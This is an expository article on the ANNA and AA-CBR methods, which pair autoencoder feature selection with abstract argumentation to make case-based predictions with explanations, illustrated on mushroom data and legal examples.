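# Combining neural networks with abstract argumentation for predictions that come with logical justifications

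## Classification, abstract argumentation and logic programs

Neural networks often classify examples very accurately, but they give no reasons for the classes they assign. Given a description of a new mushroom, a network trained on such descriptions might return "poisonous", perhaps with a number for how strongly the evidence supports that label. A person who thinks the label is wrong has no reasoning to dispute, because the output doesn't mention the mushroom's gills or smell, or any earlier mushroom it resembles. When the decision concerns a person, the law may require more than a label. Rago's *A Little of That Human Touch* cites Article 22(3) of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, which gives people at least the right to contest the decision.

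One response is to give the network only part of the work and leave the prediction to a structure that people can read. *Explanatory predictions with artificial neural networks and argumentation* (Cocarascu, Čyras and Toni, 2018) describes a system of this kind called ANNA (artificial neural networks with argumentation). A neural network ranks the features of the labelled mushrooms, and ANNA keeps only the highest-ranked ones. Each labelled mushroom, reduced to those features, becomes an argument for its own label, and arguments for opposite labels can attack one another. For a new mushroom, ANNA works out whether the default argument, the one for "edible", survives the attacks. The argument graph therefore makes the prediction, and the arguments that decided it serve as the explanation.

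*Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) defines an explanation as the details and reasons that underlie a system's functioning and its outputs. It sorts explanations by the question they answer: why this outcome, why not a different one, what if the information had been different, and how to modify the system to get a better result. A graph of arguments and counter-arguments looks well suited to answering "why" and "why not". But the paper also warns that a reasoning system is hardly explainable just because it works with symbols. That warning applies to ANNA, since one of its mushroom graphs contains 306 trimmed examples. There is also little evidence that such graphs help people. *Argumentation and Machine Learning* (Rago, Čyras and colleagues, 2024), a survey of work that combines the two fields, calls the lack of user studies a crucial gap.

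### Features, networks and autoencoders

Binary classification means assigning each example to one of two classes, such as edible and poisonous. In the argumentation literature, the classes are called outcomes.

A binary feature is a property that an example either has or lacks. An attribute with several possible values, such as colour, becomes one binary feature per value ("colour is brown", "colour is white"). The mushroom data that Cocarascu and colleagues used has 22 attributes, which become 126 binary features. Each mushroom can then be represented as a row of 126 zeros and ones, which neural networks use, or equivalently as the set of features it has, which argument graphs use.

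A feed-forward neural network consists of layers of simple units, and numbers pass through the layers only from input to output. Each unit multiplies every incoming number by a weight, sums the results, adds its own constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the total. A common choice is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs are close to the desired ones.

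Consider a made-up unit with two inputs, "foul smell" with weight 2 and "broad gills" with weight −1, and a bias of −0.5. A mushroom with both features gives 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and σ(0.5) is about 0.62. Without the broad gills, the total is 1.5 and the output is about 0.82. This unit is easy to read because a foul smell raises the output and broad gills lower it. A network is harder to read because it has many more weights. A hidden layer (a layer between input and output) of 22 units on top of 126 features already has 126 × 22 = 2,772 weights leading into it, and the output then combines the results of all 22 units.

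An autoencoder is a feed-forward network that learns to reproduce its own input. The input passes through a hidden layer with fewer units than there are features, so the network must learn a compressed code from which it can rebuild the original. In ANNA, the encoder computes f(X) = σ(XW⁽¹⁾) from the input row X, and the decoder computes σ(f(X)W⁽²⁾), where W⁽¹⁾ and W⁽²⁾ are weight matrices. Neither formula has a bias term. Training an autoencoder doesn't use the labels "edible" and "poisonous", because the target is the input itself.

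### Arguments, attacks and the grounded extension

*On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) provides the theory behind the half of ANNA that makes predictions. It aims to give a precise account of the old saying "The one who has the last word laughs best".

Dung defines an argumentation framework as a pair (AR, attacks), where AR is a set of arguments and attacks is a set of ordered pairs of arguments. The pair (A, B) means that A attacks B. The theory depends only on which arguments attack which, not on what an argument says or how it is built. This makes it usable for classification, because anything, such as a row in a table of mushrooms, can be an argument as long as someone specifies what it attacks.

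Whether to accept an argument depends on whether it is defended. A set S of arguments defends an argument A if, for every argument B that attacks A, some member of S attacks B. Dung calls such an A acceptable with respect to S. Every set, including the empty set, therefore defends an argument that has no attackers.

The grounded extension is the set of arguments that a cautious reasoner accepts. Its construction goes in steps:

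- G₀ contains all arguments that nothing attacks.
- G₁ contains all arguments that G₀ defends.
- Each later set Gᵢ₊₁ contains all arguments that Gᵢ defends, and the construction stops when a step adds nothing new.

In a chain of three arguments, A attacks B and B attacks C. Nothing attacks A, so G₀ = {A}. G₀ defends C because A attacks C's only attacker, B. It does not defend B, because B's attacker is A and nothing attacks A. Hence G₁ = {A, C}. The next step yields {A, C} again, so this is the grounded extension, which includes C even though B attacks it.

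If a fourth argument D attacks A, only D is unattacked, so G₀ = {D}. D defends B by attacking A, B's only attacker. C loses its defender, so the construction ends with {D, B}. Adding D reverses the verdict on all three earlier arguments. Similarly, one more labelled example can overturn a prediction in a classifier built this way.

Dung gives a more compact definition of the same set. Let F(S) be the set of all arguments that S defends. Adding arguments to S never removes any from F(S), so applying F repeatedly, starting from the empty set, only adds arguments. The grounded extension is the least fixed point of F, the smallest set S for which F(S) = S. Every framework has exactly one grounded extension. In a finite graph, the step-by-step construction reaches it after at most as many additions as there are arguments.

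Cycles make things harder, and Dung's own opening example contains one. Two people from countries at war argue about who is blocking negotiations. The first says that his government cannot negotiate because the other government does not recognise it. The second replies that the first government does not recognise his either. These two arguments attack each other, and if the exchange ended there the grounded extension would be empty: each argument has an attacker, so the construction has nothing to start from. Then the first speaker adds that the other government is a terrorist government. This third argument attacks the reply, and nothing attacks it in turn. The construction accepts it at once, it defends the speaker's opening argument, and the grounded extension contains both of his arguments. He has had the last word. (Whether he deserved it is outside the theory, which has no view on whether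 an attack is fair.)

When two arguments attack each other, there is often no other argument that settles the conflict. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, a retrospective published 25 years after Dung's paper under the same title, gives a medical example. Argument A supports one drug because the guidelines prescribe it, and B supports another because a recent trial found it more effective. C is the objection that the trial rests on too little evidence, and D is the reply that other experts consider the evidence sufficient. A and B attack each other, C and D attack each other, and C also attacks B. Every argument has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty. For such cases, Dung defined less cautious notions of acceptance, including the stable extension, a set whose members do not attack one another and which attacks every argument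 outside it. The drug example has three stable extensions, {A, C}, {A, D} and {B, D}, and the theory gives no reason to choose one over the others. A classifier needs one answer, which is a good reason to keep cycles out of its graph.

In a finite graph without cycles, an argument belongs to the grounded extension exactly when none of its attackers does. This follows from two of Dung's results. In such a graph, a walk from an argument to one of its attackers, then to an attacker of that attacker, and so on, must end. Dung calls frameworks with this property well-founded and proves that their grounded extension is also stable. He also shows that a set is stable exactly when it consists of all the arguments it does not attack.

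The condition about cycles is needed because, if A and B attack each other and there are no other attacks, A is outside the grounded extension even though its only attacker, B, is also outside it. Without cycles, an algorithm can find the grounded extension in one pass over the graph. It accepts the arguments that nothing attacks, rejects the arguments they attack, accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and continues in this way. ANNA's graphs have no cycles because a labelled example attacks only examples with fewer features.

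### Rules with exceptions

ANNA can also state its graph as a set of rules, in the notation of logic programming. A rule has the form

```
h ← p1, ..., ps, not q1, ..., not qt
```

where h, the p's and the q's are atoms, that is, simple statements such as "it is a bird". The part on the left is the head and the part on the right is the body. The rule reads: h holds if all the p's hold and none of the q's does. A fact is a rule with an empty body, so its head holds unconditionally.

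In logic programs, "not" stands for negation as failure, which means that "not q" holds when q cannot be proved. *Logic Programming and Negation* (Apt and Bol, 1994) gives the example of a timetable, which lists only the trains that run. A traveller who finds no train listed at 9:40 concludes that there is none.

The stock example of a rule with an exception, which Apt and Bol also discuss, is about a bird named Tweety. Without its variables the program looks like this:

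```
bird ←
flies ← bird, not abnormal
abnormal ← penguin
```

A logic program can state that Tweety is a bird, that birds fly unless something is abnormal about them, and that penguins are abnormal in this respect. "Flies" follows because nothing proves "penguin", and so nothing proves "abnormal". Adding the fact `penguin ←` makes "abnormal" provable, which blocks the rule about flying, so "flies" no longer follows. Logicians call this reasoning nonmonotonic because a new premise can remove an old conclusion, which never happens in classical logic. The four-argument chain behaved the same way when D was added.

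Negation as failure can also produce paradoxes. For example, the rule `p ← not p` derives p from the failure to prove p. Apt, Blair and Walker, in *Towards a Theory of Declarative Knowledge*, trace most such paradoxes to negating something whose meaning is not yet settled. Their remedy is stratification, which divides a program's rules into layers so that each rule applies "not" only to atoms that lower layers define completely. A rule may still use atoms from its own layer without "not", so "X is married to Y if Y is married to X" is allowed.

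We can test whether a program is stratified by drawing an arrow from the head of each rule to every atom in its body and marking the arrows that lead to atoms under "not". The program is stratified exactly when no cycle contains a marked arrow. The Tweety program is stratified, since "bird", "penguin" and "abnormal" can go in the bottom layer and "flies" above them. The pair `p ← q` and `q ← not p` is not stratified, since p leads to q and q leads back to p through a "not".

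We use models to define what a stratified program entails. A model of a program is a set of atoms that contains the head of every rule whose body holds in the set. We want a small model, with nothing in it that the rules do not require, but this may not single out one model. For example, {bird, flies} and {bird, abnormal} are both models of the Tweety program, and removing any atom from either set would break a rule. The second model is unreasonable because the program gives no grounds for calling Tweety abnormal.

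The perfect model, a notion that Apt and Bol credit to Przymusinski, uses priorities to rule out the counterintuitive model {bird, abnormal}. "Flies" depends on "abnormal" through a "not", so "abnormal" has the higher priority, which means that keeping it false matters more. A model N is preferable to another model M if, for every atom that N has and M lacks, there is an atom of higher priority that M has and N lacks. A model is perfect if no other model is preferable to it. In the example, {bird, flies} has "flies" where {bird, abnormal} has the higher-priority atom "abnormal", so {bird, flies} is preferable and is the perfect model.

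Every stratified program has exactly one perfect model, which can be found without comparing models. We take the smallest model of the bottom layer, hold it fixed, extend it by the smallest amount that satisfies the next layer, and continue to the top. For Tweety, the bottom layer yields {bird}, and since "abnormal" is absent, the upper layer adds "flies". With the penguin fact included, the bottom layer yields {bird, penguin, abnormal} and the upper layer adds nothing. The rules of some programs can be divided into layers in more than one way, but Apt, Blair and Walker proved that every such division gives the same model. Cocarascu and colleagues call an atom provable when it belongs to this model.

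Argument graphs and logic programs are close relatives. Dung himself showed that one can treat argumentation as logic programming with negation as failure. The chain in which A attacks B and B attacks C, for instance, becomes three rules, with acc(A) for "A is acceptable":

```
acc(A) ←
acc(B) ← not acc(A)
acc(C) ← not acc(B)
```

The perfect model is {acc(A), acc(C)}, which matches the grounded extension {A, C}. A cycle of attacks would become a cycle through "not", so a graph without cycles gives a stratified program. ANNA's rules are more elaborate because they also check which features a new mushroom has.

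### Three ways to combine a network with arguments

Designers have joined neural networks and argument graphs in three main arrangements, and they differ in what the explanation explains.

In ANNA, the neural network prepares the features and a graph of arguments makes the prediction from them. The same graph supplies the explanation, so the explanation cannot misdescribe how the features led to the prediction. But it doesn't cover how the network prepared the features. If the network dropped the one feature that would have prevented a mushroom from being labelled "poisonous", no argument in the graph mentions it, and a person who contests the prediction may not know that the feature was ever available.

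Another approach translates a trained network into an argument graph. The network's units, or groups of them, become arguments, and the connections become attacks and supports, usually with numerical weights. Because the network exists independently of the explanation, the explanation can be wrong about it. The explanation therefore has to meet a standard called faithfulness, which Rago describes as how closely an explanation aligns with the model. Rago reports that multi-layer perceptrons, the plain feed-forward networks described above, map directly to one particular type of argument graph. The exact graph is as large as the network, so some researchers shrink the network before translating it, which makes the graph easier to read but may make it less faithful.

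The remaining arrangement trains the network and the argument graph together. As in ANNA, the graph is part of the model that makes the prediction, but here the network is not trained first. It therefore learns to extract features that help the arguments predict well.

Rago and colleagues divide the field in a similar way. They call an approach segmented when the output of one component is the input of the other, approximated when one component mimics the other, and synergistic when the two merge into one model. They admit that the boundaries are not clear-cut. An exact translation of a network does not fit the word "approximated" well, since a graph that computes the same function is arguably the network itself in another notation.

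## How the neural network selects the features

After the neural network has ranked the features, ANNA does not use it again, even to classify a new mushroom. The ranking still limits which features the arguments can include, so the way the network ranks them matters a good deal.

### Ranking 126 features

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Mushroom* (1987) draws on a field guide to describe 8,124 hypothetical samples of 23 species. It lists the possible values of each attribute, such as nine odours, twelve gill colours and two gill sizes. Each value becomes a binary feature, which gives 126 features if "missing" counts as a value of the attribute "stalk root". Each mushroom has exactly 22 of these features, one for each attribute.

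Some of the 126 features carry no information. OpenML, a public collection of datasets, counts only the values that occur in the table. Based on its counts, nine features are true of no mushroom, including two gill attachments and one gill spacing, and one veil type is true of every mushroom.

ANNA's autoencoder has a hidden layer of H units, where H is 22 or 30. The encoder's weight matrix W⁽¹⁾ has 126 rows, one for each feature, and H columns. Because the input x contains only zeros and ones, each hidden unit adds up its weights for the 22 features the mushroom has, then applies the sigmoid. Each of the 126 outputs lies between 0 and 1 and works as an estimate of how likely the mushroom is to have the corresponding feature.

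Training adjusts the weights of the encoder and the decoder to reduce the binary cross-entropy. For a mushroom with input x and output x̂, this is

−Σₖ [xₖ ln x̂ₖ + (1 − xₖ) ln(1 − x̂ₖ)].

If a mushroom smells foul and the output for "foul" is 0.9, that feature adds −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, to the loss. An output of 0.1 would add about 2.30. Cocarascu and colleagues also tried the activation functions tanh and ReLU, and reported the settings that performed best.

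ANNA ranks the features by averaging each input's weights in W⁽¹⁾, a step the paper describes in one sentence. The score of feature i is thus (1/H) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ⁽¹⁾, and ANNA keeps the 22 features with the highest scores. There are also 22 attributes, but the method does not require one value from each, so the top 22 could include several odours and no habitat.

### Cutting the examples down

Let F be the set of features that ANNA keeps. For a labelled mushroom with features X and label o, ANNA removes every feature outside F, which leaves (X ∩ F, o). It does the same to the features of new mushrooms before classifying them.

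The arguments would hardly work without feature selection. One example can attack another only if it has all of the other's features and at least one more, which is impossible when every example has 22 features. The mushroom examples could then attack the default argument but not one another.

The predictions would also be worse without trimming. An example is relevant to a new mushroom only if the mushroom has all of the example's features. If every example kept all 22 attributes, ANNA would call a new mushroom edible unless it exactly matched a poisonous example.

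Dropping features lets one example's feature set contain another's, because an example can then have no feature for some attributes. Suppose three mushrooms are described only by their caps: one is red, smooth and flat, another is red, scaly and flat, and the last is red, scaly and convex. Each has three features, and no mushroom's set contains another's. If ANNA keeps only "red", "scaly" and "convex", the sets become {red}, {red, scaly} and {red, scaly, convex}, and each contains the one before it. Satoh, Cocarascu and colleagues (2018) use these three sets as their illustration in *Explaining Predictions from Data Argumentatively*, a set of slides on the same method. If ANNA also kept "smooth", the first set would become {red, smooth}, and neither of the others would contain it.

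Trimming also merges mushrooms that no longer differ. The graph with 306 examples came from 5,000 training mushrooms, or about 16 mushrooms per argument.

### Coherence

If ANNA cuts too much, mushrooms with different labels become indistinguishable. Cocarascu and colleagues therefore require the trimmed data to be coherent, so that no two examples have the same features and different labels. Their illustration gives one attribute two values at once, which is a slip. Cocarascu, Stylianou and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Empowered Argumentation for Dialectically Explainable Predictions*, print a corrected version. It has five attributes, a₁ to a₅, with four possible values each, which makes 20 features. Four of these survive, under the names a, b, c and d. The training data contain three examples:

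- {a, a₂ = v₂, a₅ = v₁} with label o₂
- {a, a₃ = v₃} with label o₂
- {a, b} with label o₁

After trimming, the first two examples both become ({a}, o₂) and merge, while ({a, b}, o₁) is unchanged. The result is coherent. If {a, a₅ = v₁} is added with label o₁, it becomes ({a}, o₁), which clashes with ({a}, o₂), so these four features are not enough. Also keeping a₅ = v₁ would separate the new example from the second one but not from the first, which has that value too. Keeping both a₅ = v₁ and a₂ = v₂ resolves the clash.

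Adding features never destroys coherence. Suppose F gives coherent data and F′ contains F. If two examples X and Y look the same under F′, meaning X ∩ F′ = Y ∩ F′, then intersecting both sides with F gives X ∩ F = Y ∩ F. The examples therefore also look the same under F and must have the same label. This means ANNA can start with a few features and add more in ranked order until the data are coherent. It should stop there, because further features tend to break containment, and with all 126 features no containment is left.

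Cocarascu and colleagues suggest this procedure, but in their experiments they fixed the number of features at 22 by trial. A fixed number does not guarantee coherence. Cocarascu, Stylianou and colleagues write that the trimmed mushroom data are coherent "by construction", but do not describe the construction.

The proof also implies that if two examples clash with all 126 features, they clash under every selection. Two mushrooms with the same features X and opposite labels both become X ∩ F for any selection F, and they keep their opposite labels. The 2018 paper is therefore wrong to call the trimmed data "devoid of noise" even when the original data were incoherent. By its own definition, trimming removes features but never removes or relabels an example, so a search for a coherent F in incoherent data would go through the whole ranking and fail. The same paper leaves relaxing coherence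 "to deal with noise" to future work, which fits the definition better. The mushroom experiments could not have exposed the mistake, because the original mushroom data are coherent.

The coherence test has another gap, which involves the default argument, ({}, edible). If a poisonous mushroom has none of the features in F, it becomes ({}, poisonous). This example passes the test because coherence compares examples only with one another. But in the 2018 definition an attacker needs strictly more features than its target, so the example cannot attack the default argument, and ANNA classifies the mushroom as edible. The 2020 definition closes the gap because it lets two arguments with the same features and different labels attack each other.

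Clashes, where cases with identical features have different outcomes, are common in real data. *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation (with Appendix)* (Paulino-Passos and Toni, 2021) gives two possible causes. A case may be recorded wrongly, or the features may be too few to express a difference that matters. In the paper's example, two homicide defendants have identical descriptions but opposite verdicts, perhaps because one was a minor and no feature recorded it. ANNA's trimming of features can cause this second kind of clash on its own, and keeping more features removes it.

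When no available feature resolves a clash, someone has to change the examples. *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning* (Paulino-Passos and Toni, 2023) compares keeping the clashing examples, removing them, and giving all examples with the same features the label that most of them had. In tests on predicting reoffending from the records of 6,172 US defendants, the majority label worked best, with an average accuracy of 64.1%, compared with 49.1% when the clashing examples were kept. On simulated claims for a welfare benefit, removing the clashing examples sometimes left a graph with very few cases, or with only the default argument.

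### What the ranking rewards

The autoencoder trains without labels, so its weights reflect what helps to rebuild a mushroom's description, which may have little to do with whether the mushroom is poisonous. The method uses labels only in the coherence check. *Quick and Robust Feature Selection* (Atashgahi, Sokar and colleagues, 2020), which also selects features with an autoencoder, describes the search without labels as done "blindly" and notes that researchers consider it much harder than selection with labels.

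*Mushroom Database*, the dataset's documentation, includes short rules from Wlodek Duch that give an idea of what the labels could contribute. Under his first rule, a mushroom is poisonous unless it smells of almond, anise or nothing. This rule alone is 98.52% accurate and misses 120 poisonous mushrooms. Adding a second rule, that a green spore print means poisonous, reduces the misses to 48, and two more rules catch the rest. This also shows that the data are coherent, because no rules about features could always be right if identical mushrooms had different labels. Together, the four rules use six attributes and need only eight of the 126 binary features.

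An autoencoder might well neglect the green spore print. This feature identifies 72 poisonous mushrooms that the odour rule misses, but they make up less than 1% of the data, so reconstructing their spore prints badly would barely raise the average loss. The feature still matters a great deal to someone about to eat one of these mushrooms. ANNA may have kept this feature, but the paper names only one of ANNA's 22 features, broad gills.

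Averaging the weights causes a separate problem, because positive and negative weights cancel. Suppose a network has two hidden units, and feature A has weights 4 and −4 while feature B has 0.5 and 0.5. A has a large effect on both units, but its average is 0, so B ranks above it. Other autoencoder methods avoid this. Atashgahi and colleagues add up the absolute values of a feature's weights. *AutoEncoder Inspired Unsupervised Feature Selection* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2017), which the ANNA paper cites, uses the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

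| Score | A: (4, −4) | B: (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average (ANNA) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sum of absolute weights (Atashgahi and colleagues) | 8 | 1 |
| Root of summed squares (Han and colleagues) | 5.66 | 0.71 |

Han and colleagues also add to the loss a penalty that pushes all the weights of a redundant feature towards zero together. ANNA's loss has no such term, so even a better score would separate useful from redundant features less sharply.

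With tanh, the plain average is nearly meaningless. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), flipping the sign of every weight into and out of one hidden unit leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Doing this to the second unit in the example changes A's weights to 4 and 4, and B's to 0.5 and −0.5. A now ranks first, although the network computes the same function. The sigmoid in ANNA's formulas doesn't have this exact symmetry, but positive and negative weights can still cancel in the average.

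The lack of bias terms could also affect the ranking. Every mushroom has the same veil type, so that input is always 1 and its weights can act as the missing biases in the hidden layer. Training might therefore give it large weights, and it would then take one of the 22 places even though it cannot help tell mushrooms apart.

Perhaps the code averaged absolute values, which would avoid the cancellation, but both the 2018 and the 2020 paper mention only an average of the weights. ANNA predicted the mushroom labels well, so the 22 features must have been somewhat useful. But the experiments don't isolate what the autoencoder contributed, because the decision trees in the comparison received the same 22 features. A comparison with 22 features chosen at random, or chosen using the labels, would have been more informative.

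### Other ways to choose features

DEAr (data-empowered argumentation), the 2020 generalisation of ANNA, allows different methods of selecting features. Cocarascu, Stylianou and colleagues used the same autoencoder for the mushrooms. For text, they had 1,000 short sentences from Amazon reviews and 1,000 from IMDb film reviews. They considered this too little data to train an autoencoder, so they used random forests, which are collections of decision trees, each trained on a different sample of the data. The forests had 150 trees and selected 200, 500 or 800 words that help to separate positive from negative sentences, so the labels do guide this selection. In some runs they first merged words of similar meaning, replacing "amazing" and "terrific" with "great".

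For images, DEAr uses all the binary attributes that people had already annotated, 40 for each celebrity photograph in one dataset and 64 for each image in the other, rather than selecting features for the examples. Containment still works because each image's set includes only the attributes that apply to it, so the sets differ in size. After the team removed duplicates, both datasets happened to be coherent. DEAr uses a chi-squared test, which measures how far a feature and a label depart from statistical independence, only to pick the single feature of the default argument. The test chose "Wearing Lipstick" for the default outcome "female" and "Skin" for "person".

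Paulino-Passos and Toni (2023) warn that naively converting a table into binary features may perform badly, so they train a decision tree to predict the labels and turn each of its yes-or-no tests into a feature. In their example, a defendant aged 20 with two prior offences gets {age ≤ 21, priors ≤ 3}, and one aged 19 with ten prior offences gets only {age ≤ 21}. A failed test adds no feature, so one defendant's features can contain all of another's without any having to be removed. The method also handles numbers such as ages, which ANNA would have to divide into categories first. Raw images do not come with attributes, so *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (2025) uses a neural network to recognise the objects that the arguments refer to.

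## How labelled examples become an argument graph that predicts

ANNA turns the trimmed examples into an argument graph with a method called abstract argumentation for case-based reasoning (AA-CBR), which Čyras, Satoh and Toni proposed in 2016 with legal cases in mind. In *Explanation for case-based reasoning via abstract argumentation*, they describe case-based reasoning as assessing a new situation by recalling past ones and using those most similar to it. The nearest-neighbour algorithm does this by measuring distances, while AA-CBR only checks whether one case has all the features of another.

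### The definition

AA-CBR needs a set of features and two outcomes, one of which someone picks as the default. Let − stand for the default outcome and + for the other. In the mushroom data, − means edible and + means poisonous. A case is a pair (X, o), where X is a set of features and o is an outcome. The arguments are the cases in a finite, coherent collection, plus the default argument ({}, −), which has no features.

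An argument (X, o) attacks an argument (Y, p) if three conditions hold:

1. The outcomes o and p differ.
2. X contains every feature in Y and at least one more.
3. No case with the attacker's outcome o has a feature set strictly between Y and X.

Cocarascu and colleagues call condition 2 specificity and condition 3 concision. Specificity makes the attacker an exception to its target, with all the target's features, at least one more, and the other outcome. Concision keeps only the smallest exceptions, so a case cannot attack its target if another case with the attacker's outcome lies between them. In the slides by Satoh and colleagues, {red} and {red, scaly} are poisonous and {red, scaly, convex} is edible. The case {red, scaly} does not attack the default argument, because {red} lies between them and is also poisonous. But {red, scaly, convex} does attack {red}, because the case between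 them, {red, scaly}, is poisonous rather than edible.

To classify a new case with features N, AA-CBR adds an argument (N, ?) that attacks every irrelevant case, meaning every case with a feature that is not in N. Nothing attacks (N, ?), and it cannot attack the default argument, which has no features. AA-CBR then computes the grounded extension and predicts − if the default argument is in the extension and + otherwise.

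### A worked example

Cocarascu and colleagues illustrate the method with four features, a to d, and four cases: ({a}, +), ({b}, +), ({b, d}, +) and ({a, c}, −). The new case is {a, d}. (Their paper marks the opposite outcome with a bar over the symbol for the default one. Plain-text copies lose the bar, and all four cases then seem to have the same outcome.)

| Attacker | Targets | Why |
|---|---|---|
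| ({a}, +) | ({}, −) | One feature more, nothing in between |
| ({b}, +) | ({}, −) | One feature more, nothing in between |
| ({a, c}, −) | ({a}, +) | One feature more, nothing in between |
| ({b, d}, +) | none | ({b}, +) blocks its attack on ({}, −) |
| ({a, d}, ?) | ({b}, +), ({b, d}, +), ({a, c}, −) | The new case lacks b and c |

Only the new case has no attackers, so G₀ = {({a, d}, ?)}. The new case attacks ({a, c}, −), which is the only attacker of ({a}, +), and so defends ({a}, +). It does not defend the default argument, because it doesn't attack ({a}, +). So G₁ = {({a, d}, ?), ({a}, +)}, and the next step adds nothing. The default argument is not in the grounded extension, so AA-CBR predicts +.

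The prediction makes sense because feature a on its own led to +, and the one recorded exception requires c, which the new case doesn't have. Feature d doesn't affect the prediction.

### Nearest cases and the choice of default

A past case is nearest to N if N has all its features and no larger past case also fits inside N. Paulino-Passos and Toni (2020) prove in *Cautious Monotonicity in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation* that if the data are coherent and all the nearest cases share an outcome, AA-CBR predicts that outcome. In the worked example, {a} is the only case that fits inside {a, d}, and its outcome is +.

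The proof first shows that every accepted past case, and the default argument if accepted, has the shared outcome o. Suppose an argument with the other outcome were accepted. Some nearest case would contain it, so at least one case with outcome o would attack it. That attacker is relevant to N, so the new case does not attack it. Instead, another argument with the other outcome would have to attack it, and that argument would have to enter the grounded extension at an earlier step. Repeating the reasoning leads back to the first step, where there is no earlier argument, so the supposition is false. Therefore, if o is +, the default argument cannot be accepted. If o is −, none of the default argument's attackers is accepted. Because the graph has no cycles, an accepted argument attacks each of these attackers, so the default argument is accepted.

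Paulino-Passos and Toni also prove that irrelevant cases do not affect the prediction, so a program could delete them before building the graph instead of letting the new case attack them.

The theorem does not cover new cases whose nearest cases disagree, or new cases with no relevant past case. For those, the choice of default can determine the prediction. If we keep the four cases of the worked example but change the default argument to ({}, +), only ({a, c}, −) attacks it.

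| New case | Nearest cases | Prediction if − is the default | Prediction if + is the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, d} | {a} (+) | + | + |
| {a, c} | {a, c} (−) | − | − |
| {a, b, c} | {b} (+) and {a, c} (−) | + | − |
| {d} | none | − | + |

For {a, b, c}, the prediction is the opposite of the default, whichever default is chosen. A single unanswered exception defeats the default argument, and each nearest case is an unanswered exception to one of the two defaults.

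In the 2018 paper, Cocarascu and colleagues describe the default as the prediction one can legitimately make without any information. For mushrooms they chose "edible", although a careful forager would not assume this. In the 2020 paper on DEAr, they explain that they chose the default that performed best. They add that once a mushroom has features, the edible verdict has to be justified by countering all the relevant poisonous examples. This requirement offers little protection when no poisonous example is relevant to a mushroom, because ANNA will then call it edible.

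### DEAr's general version

DEAr keeps the construction but leaves three parts of it open:

- A partial order ≽ replaces containment, and X ≽ Y means that X is at least as informative as Y. Every description is at least as informative as itself, two different descriptions cannot each be at least as informative as the other, and the relation carries over along chains.
- Any relation can define which examples are irrelevant to a new one, as long as no example is irrelevant to a new example with the same description.
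- The default argument can have any description, not just the empty set.

One example attacks another if their labels differ, the attacker is strictly more informative, and no example with the attacker's label lies strictly between them. Two examples with the same description but different labels also attack each other. This construction becomes AA-CBR, plus the rule for identical descriptions, when examples are ordered by containment, an example is irrelevant if it has a feature the new example lacks, and the default argument is ({}, −).

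Theorem 3.1 of the DEAr paper states three properties of the resulting graph:

1. The grounded extension always contains the new example.
2. If the data are coherent, the graph has no cycles.
3. If the data are coherent, the grounded extension contains either the default argument or something that attacks it.

Property 1 holds because nothing attacks the new example. Property 2 holds because coherence rules out mutual attacks, so attacks among the labelled examples run only from more informative examples to less informative ones, as in ANNA. Property 3 follows because the grounded extension of such a graph is stable, so it attacks every argument outside it. Property 3 matters for explanations because whenever the default argument is not accepted, some accepted argument attacks it.

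As stated, properties 2 and 3 are not quite true, because the coherence test leaves out the default argument. If the only example is ({}, +), it and the default argument ({}, −) attack each other, which creates a cycle in the graph. The grounded extension then contains only the new example, which attacks neither of them. The theorem holds if the dataset is still coherent after the default argument is added.

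The extra freedom also means that the nearest-case theorem is not guaranteed to hold. The theorem requires what Paulino-Passos and Toni call a regular graph, in which "irrelevant" means exactly "not below the new case in the order" and the default argument has the least informative description. Suppose instead that the default argument for a set of photographs is ({wearing lipstick}, female), with irrelevance defined as in AA-CBR. Every new photograph without lipstick then attacks the default argument directly and gets the label "male", whatever the other examples are.

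A related failure affects an earlier variant of AA-CBR, which compares cases by their features and then by the stage a process had reached. Researchers had used it to predict whether bills would pass the UK Parliament. *Preference-Based Abstract Argumentation for Case-Based Reasoning (with Appendix)* (Gould, Paulino-Passos and colleagues, 2024) constructs an example in which a past case has exactly the same features and stages as the new case, but the variant predicts the opposite outcome.

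### Conflicting duplicates

The data can contain clashing cases, such as the two homicide defendants with identical descriptions and opposite verdicts. Let "not guilty" be the default, and suppose a third defendant faces the same charge. The past cases are ({homicide}, +), the conviction, and ({homicide}, −), the acquittal. Under DEAr's definition they attack each other, and the conviction also attacks the default argument. The new case attacks nothing. No accepted argument defends either past case, so the grounded extension contains only the new case. Because the default argument is not in the extension, the prediction is "guilty".

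Paulino-Passos and Toni object that the clash itself has decided the outcome, since AA-CBR has rejected every past case. Adding more defendants makes the example worse. The cases form a set, so a hundred acquittals with the same description count as one, and a single conviction still produces the verdict "guilty". ANNA's 2018 definition has no attacks between cases with identical descriptions, but it would give the same verdict because nothing would attack the conviction.

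AA-CBR predicts − only if the default argument is accepted and predicts + otherwise, so an unresolved conflict above the default argument counts in favour of +. This errs on the safe side in the mushroom data, but in a criminal court it would favour conviction whenever the precedents contradict each other, contrary to the presumption of innocence.

### When a correct prediction changes other predictions

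Adding a case that AA-CBR predicted correctly to its data can change its predictions for other cases, even though the added case only confirms what the graph already implied. This is possible because AA-CBR lacks cautious monotonicity, as Paulino-Passos and Toni prove. In logic, cautious monotonicity means that adding a conclusion to the premises never removes another conclusion. For a classifier, it means that training on its own predictions would change nothing.

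Their counterexample has four past cases:

- ({homicide}, guilty)
- ({homicide, self-defence}, not guilty)
- ({defamation}, guilty)
- ({defamation, truth}, not guilty)

The default is again "not guilty". Ann is accused of both crimes. She killed in self-defence, but her defamatory statement was false, so her features are homicide, self-defence and defamation. The self-defence case attacks the homicide conviction, but no relevant case attacks the defamation conviction, so AA-CBR predicts "guilty". Bob's case is the same except that his statement was true. Relevant cases now attack both convictions, so AA-CBR predicts "not guilty".

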